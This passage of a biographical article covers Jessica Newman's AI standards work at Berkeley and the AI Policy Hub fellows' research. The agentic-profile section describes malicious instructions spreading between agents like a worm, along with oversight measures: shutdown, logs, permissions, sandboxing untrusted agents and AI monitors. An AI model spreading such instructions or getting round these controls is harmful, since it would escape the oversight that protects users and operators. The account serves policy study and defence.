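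They used only public information and applied the guidance after the companies had finished the models. They could therefore rate a developer too low if it kept careful practices secret, or too high if its polished public documents hid poor ones. The trial shows that outsiders can apply the guidance to a real model. It doesn't show whether following the guidance makes a model safer, because none of the four developers had used the profile while building theirs. The team repeated the exercise on newer models for version 1.1.

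### What voluntary guidance cannot enforce

Developers can ignore the profile without penalty. Those that follow it set their own limits on acceptable risk, so two companies could both comply and reach opposite decisions about the same dangerous model. Competition adds to the problem by giving companies a reason to skip expensive tests to save time.

In the 2022 guidance, Barrett and colleagues described voluntary guidance of this kind as "soft law". Insurers or courts may expect a company to follow recognised guidance as evidence of reasonable care, and regulators sometimes turn voluntary standards into binding rules. The Berkeley team also matched its recommendations to the European Union's AI Act, which binds companies that offer AI products there. A developer could therefore use the profile to prepare for legal duties it already had.

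But the team didn't think this was enough. In December 2023, Barrett and colleagues called for mandatory standards for developers of these models, and for regulators with the power and money to enforce them. They took the recent leadership crisis at OpenAI as a warning about commitments that depend on executives' support. Their proposal went further than Newman's general defence of regulation in 2018.

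Version 1.1 of the profile, published in January 2025, directed developers to a US executive order that required the makers of the most powerful models to report the results of safety tests. The White House rescinded the order on 20 January. The profile had never depended on government enforcement, so it could outlast the order but couldn't replace the reporting requirement.

### Her 2026 work on AI agents

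Version 1.1 left AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, for later. The team addressed them in the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile of February 2026. Nada Madkour was its first author and Newman the second of six, so it is unclear which parts were Newman's. In August 2026, other researchers cited the profile in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*.

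General AI guidance fits agents poorly because it focuses on the model, while an agent can also use software tools, remember earlier work and delegate tasks to other agents. The profile warns that an agent may seem safe on its own but cause harm when it interacts with others, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). A malicious instruction could spread from one agent to the next like a computer worm. Developers should therefore test groups of agents as well as each agent alone.

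The profile sorts agents into six levels of autonomy. At level 0 a person controls everything directly, and at level 5 the user only observes. Agents at the top two levels need extra safeguards, including emergency shutdown, detailed activity logs and strict permission controls. An agent should have access only to the tools and data it needs. If its developers can't follow its reasoning well enough, they should treat it as untrusted and confine it to an environment where it can't affect the outside world unobserved.

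Some of these safeguards create problems of their own. Detailed logs help investigators find out what an agent did, but they can also be used for surveillance, so the profile recommends recording only what is necessary, encrypting it and limiting how long a company keeps it. Human review is hard to keep up when agents act faster than people can check them. The profile suggests using other AI systems to watch routine actions and leaving unusual or high-stakes ones to people. This saves time, but people then depend on the monitoring system to recognise what is unusual.

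The profile is voluntary, like the NIST framework it builds on, although PPC Land often writes that it "mandates" these measures. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) calls the NIST framework and similar guidance influential but largely voluntary, and argues that general-purpose frameworks were not designed for the problems agents create.

### Advisory roles

Newman also advised a number of outside bodies. Her profile at CNAS, as it stood in August 2026, lists her as a member of:

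- the OECD's Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability;
- a working group on how organisations should govern AI at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards;
- the AI Governance Forum at CNAS itself, where she had earlier served on a task force on AI and national security.

The OECD's site also lists Newman as a member of its Expert Group on AI Incidents. She had co-chaired the University of California's Presidential Working Group on Artificial Intelligence and advised the California legislature, the state's Department of Technology and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. CNAS's page was already out of date about her main job, so some of the memberships may have ended too.

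### The change of director

The agentic profile is Newman's last known publication for the initiative. Its online launch was on 11 February 2026. Bay Area Science's *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile* names Madkour as moderator and Deepika Raman, another author, as presenter, but doesn't list Newman as a speaker. Her omission alone would mean little, since directors often leave such events to their staff, but Berkeley was looking for a new director by March.

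Madkour, listed as a senior researcher in the February announcement, was director by August. Tech Policy Press still called Newman the director in June, but its profile may have been out of date. Neither Berkeley's advertisement nor the two women's online profiles give the reason Newman left or the exact date. No public announcement of a new job for her has been found, and where she works now is unknown.

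## What was the AI Policy Hub, and what did it produce?

The AI Policy Hub was a one-year fellowship at Berkeley for graduate students whose research on AI could inform policy. Newman co-directed it with Brandie Nonnecke while also working on standards. Eighteen students took part between 2022 and 2025, in three cohorts of six.

CLTC's AI Security Initiative ran the hub with the CITRIS Policy Lab. CITRIS, a technology research institute spanning four University of California campuses, set up the lab in 2018 to study how formal and informal rules affect new technology. It has since renamed the lab CITRIS Tech Policy. The lab's research topics range from personal privacy to social media's influence on democracy.

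When the two centres announced the hub on 15 March 2022, Nonnecke, who directed the lab, told CITRIS that AI policy needed a wider range of disciplines and perspectives. A year later, according to CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub hosts inaugural research symposium*, Newman said she wanted fellows to study the technical, political, social, legal and ethical sides of existing AI, and also to look ahead so that policies were "not out of date by the time they are enacted". Dafoe had raised the same problem with her on FLI's podcast.

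The Future of Life Institute (FLI), Newman's former employer, provided at least part of the hub's funding. Its October 2023 grant page, *University of California at Berkeley*, recommends $600,000 for the hub, and CITRIS later credited FLI with supporting the 2022 launch. The page gives no dates for the grant, so it is unclear whether the $600,000 paid for the first cohort, which had finished by October 2023.

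It is also unclear how the two directors divided the work. Nonnecke spoke for the hub at its launch and when the first two cohorts arrived, and both women moderated the first symposium.

### What the fellows did

Each fellow researched a specialised topic and had to develop policy recommendations from it. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), fellows received mentoring from faculty and staff, practical training, access to experts, introductions to policymakers, and a chance to present their work in public. FLI's description doesn't mention a stipend, but two fellows' papers list the hub among their funders, so the fellowship probably included some funding.

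The cohorts were:

- **2022–23:** Alexander Asemota, Micah Carroll, Angela Jin, Zoe Kahn and Cedric Whitney, all doctoral students, and Zhouyan Liu, a master's student. CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub announces its inaugural cohort* spells the last name "Lin".
- **2023–24:** Marwa Abdulhai, Jessica Dai, Ritwik Gupta, Christian Ikeokwu and Guru Vamsi Policharla from electrical engineering and computer sciences, and Janiya Peters from the School of Information. All six were doctoral students.
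- **2024–25:** Syomantak Chaudhuri, Jaiden Fairoze and Ezinne Nwankwo from electrical engineering and computer sciences, Mengyu "Ruby" Han from public policy, Audrey Mitchell from law and Laura Pathak from social welfare.

Five of the six fellows in the second cohort came from one department, a surprisingly narrow range for a programme that called itself interdisciplinary. The third cohort was much more mixed.

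Each year ended with a symposium. On 20 April 2023 the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the law professor Pamela Samuelson gave the keynotes, and all six fellows presented. On 22 April 2025 Gideon Lichfield, a former editor-in-chief of *Wired*, gave the keynote on technology journalism and the duty of policymakers and innovators to keep AI in line with public values.

CITRIS Policy Lab's *Berkeley AI Policy Symposium Showcases Next-Gen Research on Effective AI Governance* summarises the third cohort's presentations. Chaudhuri worked on letting users choose their level of privacy when a system learns from their data. Mitchell looked at safeguards for AI in legal proceedings, Nwankwo at data-driven tools in social services, and Pathak at how to involve the people AI affects. Fairoze and Han worked on where AI comes from and how it goes wrong.

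### Software evidence in criminal trials

For her project, Angela Jin studied what happens when public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer, try to challenge forensic software. Police and prosecutors use this software to analyse mixed DNA samples, recognise faces and locate gunshots. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024) draws on interviews with public defenders about their cases.

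The defenders described obstacles at every stage. Some lawyers never learned that software had been used in their case. Others asked for bug reports, or for tests under conditions like those in their case, and found that none existed. Independent experts were scarce because many experts worked for the software companies or the government, and in some places they had to wait until the end of a case for the court to pay them. One defender thought judges were reluctant to reject a tool the police called necessary because the police could influence whether judges kept their jobs.

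Statistics also caused trouble. DNA software reports a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample with how probable it is if the suspect did not. One defender described a ratio of 800 octillion and said jurors hear such a number as certainty. But the calculation assumes that the software works. If the software wrongly printed a number that large for one innocent person in 10,000, the printout could raise the odds that the suspect's DNA was in the sample by a factor of 10,000 at most, no matter how large the printed number was.

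Defenders also faced a conflict of duties. Prosecutors sometimes dropped the software evidence or offered a plea deal. This could be the best result for the client, but the lawyer then learned nothing that might help the next client.

Jin mainly recommends rigorous, independent tests of forensic software before anyone uses it in casework, so that the burden no longer falls on individual lawyers. Jin also warns lawmakers against rules that cover only software whose output becomes evidence in court. Police may use a facial recognition match to decide whom to arrest and never show it to a jury. Jin cites the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, a 2021 bill in Congress, as an example of a policy with this limit.

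The interviews are good evidence of what defenders run into, but they give only the defense's side and can't show how often the software is wrong. The case for independent testing doesn't depend on knowing that, because the tests are meant to find it out. No court or legislature appears to have acted on the study. If one did, it would be hard to credit the researchers, because others had already made the same call.

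### Synthetic data and consent

Cedric Whitney studied synthetic data, which developers generate to replace or supplement data about real people. Synthetic data seems to solve the problems of representation and consent. A company can generate more faces from groups that its dataset underrepresents, and it doesn't need anyone's consent because the faces don't belong to real people.

Whitney and a co-author argue in *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) that both benefits can be illusory. They call the first risk "diversity-washing". The dataset looks more representative, but its designers have decided what the missing people look like without giving the groups concerned a say. The second is that synthetic data lets a company get around consent. The software that generates the faces often relies on scans of real people, whose consent may be doubtful.

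This matters for law enforcement because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has usually argued in such cases that a company collected data deceptively, often without proper consent. The FTC can then make the company delete the models it trained on that data. Synthetic data weakens the deception argument and makes deletion harder, since investigators have to trace a model back through layers of generated and altered images to the original ones.

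Whitney's example is the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system wrongly flagged people in certain protected groups as likely criminals. The FTC acted because it considered this use unfair. It could also have objected earlier, because Rite Aid had trained the system on customer footage without consent. If the company had used synthetic faces, only the unfairness argument would have remained. That argument worked against Rite Aid, but the company had skipped even basic risk assessments and violated an earlier settlement. Because these cases end in settlements, nobody knows how far the FTC's powers reach.

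The recommendations are less developed than the diagnosis. Whitney and the co-author want developers to collect no more data than they need and to document where it came from. They also suggest that communities could regain some control by generating synthetic data about themselves. The first proposal would help investigators directly if someone checked the records. The second is a sketch, and they leave open how to produce less risky synthetic data and how regulators should handle consent. No known FTC case or rule draws on the paper.

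According to the acknowledgements, Whitney did the research as a fellow at the hub, and Newman and Nonnecke were among those who helped to develop it.

### Provenance and incidents

The results of the two third-cohort projects closest to Newman's own interests are harder to trace. Fairoze worked on cryptographic ways to verify where AI systems come from, which CITRIS's *2025 UC Berkeley AI Policy Research Symposium* advertised as "cryptography for AI auditing". No policy recommendation from this project is known. His two published papers on watermarks address a related problem, proving where a piece of content came from, but neither credits the hub.

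The most common method today attaches a signed record to a file. Anyone can check the signature, but the record is easy to remove. A watermark hides the information in the image itself, which makes it harder to lose, but companies keep their detectors secret because publishing one would help attackers. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, tried to combine the advantages of both:

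1. A model turns the image into an "embedding", a list of numbers that should change little if someone crops or compresses the picture.
2. The creator signs the embedding with a secret key.
3. A watermarking tool hides the embedding and the signature in the image.
4. Anyone can later extract them, check the signature with a public key, and compare the hidden embedding with a fresh one made from the image.

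They proved that this works if each component is secure, then showed that one of them isn't. An attacker who has the embedding model can forge the watermark by altering a different image until its embedding matches the signed one. One of the best models scored 0.986 at telling altered copies from unrelated images, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. After an attack that changed each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, it scored 0.057, so it nearly always ranked unrelated images as the better match.

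*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), by other researchers, takes up the result and describes such a watermark as possible in principle but impractical until embeddings become more robust. The European Union and California have passed laws on labelling AI content, and AI Frontiers' *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label* predicts that many companies will comply by using C2PA. C2PA is a standard for signed records, the method whose main weakness Fairoze and colleagues had tried to overcome.

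Han asked how best to find out about AI incidents, meaning cases in which AI causes harm or nearly does. This matters in practice because the existing databases depend heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, which human editors sort. The OECD's monitor gathers clusters of news articles, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that these sources provide little technical detail and that no law requires companies to disclose incidents to such databases. As a result, the databases may miss failures that no journalist notices.

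Newman belonged to the OECD's expert group on AI incidents, so she could have passed Han's findings to people able to use them. But the only public descriptions of the project are one line long, and they don't include what Han recommended.

### Did the work reach national policy?

*Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub*, a short CITRIS notice from March 2026 that introduces a longer account by CLTC, counts 18 fellows and 11 faculty advisers. It says the fellows "helped to embed technical defense into national policy". The number of fellows is easy to confirm from the announcements, but the policy claim is harder to confirm because the notice doesn't cite a law, agency or individual fellow to support it.

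There is little outside evidence of what the hub achieved. Jin's and Whitney's papers show that it supported serious research with clear relevance to policy, but not that any policymaker used that research. The connection between other work and the hub is uncertain. In *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), Ritwik Gupta and others argue that regulators should consider the data that accompany a model as well as the model itself. The paper came out after Gupta's fellowship year, and nothing confirms that it began as his project at the hub.

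The directors' own influence is easier to document. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists both Newman and Nonnecke among the reviewers of its draft, but that report concerned state policy, and they took part as individual experts. The claim about national policy comes from the hub itself. It may still be true, since advice to officials often leaves no public record.

### The end of the programme

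The hub seems to have stopped recruiting after its third cohort. CITRIS announced the first cohort on 2 September 2022 and the third on 3 September 2024, but its news list, *Policy*, which runs to 28 October 2026, includes no fourth. The retrospective also describes the three cohorts in the past tense. However, nobody announced a closure, and CITRIS Policy Lab's *UC Berkeley Tech Policy* still listed the fellowship in November 2025.

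The reason for the gap hasn't been established. Newman was probably still in her post at Berkeley when a fourth cohort would have started in autumn 2025, so her departure doesn't explain it. One possible reason is a change in leadership, as Nonnecke had joined the board of California's privacy agency in February 2025, and Camille Crittenden was directing CITRIS Tech Policy by November 2026. FLI's grant may also have run out.

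CITRIS has since started other programmes for students, including a responsible technology fellowship that offers internships in government. It invited applications in October 2025 and opened a second round a year later to undergraduates and graduates at all four of its campuses. Interns have less freedom to choose a research question than hub fellows had, but much more direct access to the officials who might use their findings.
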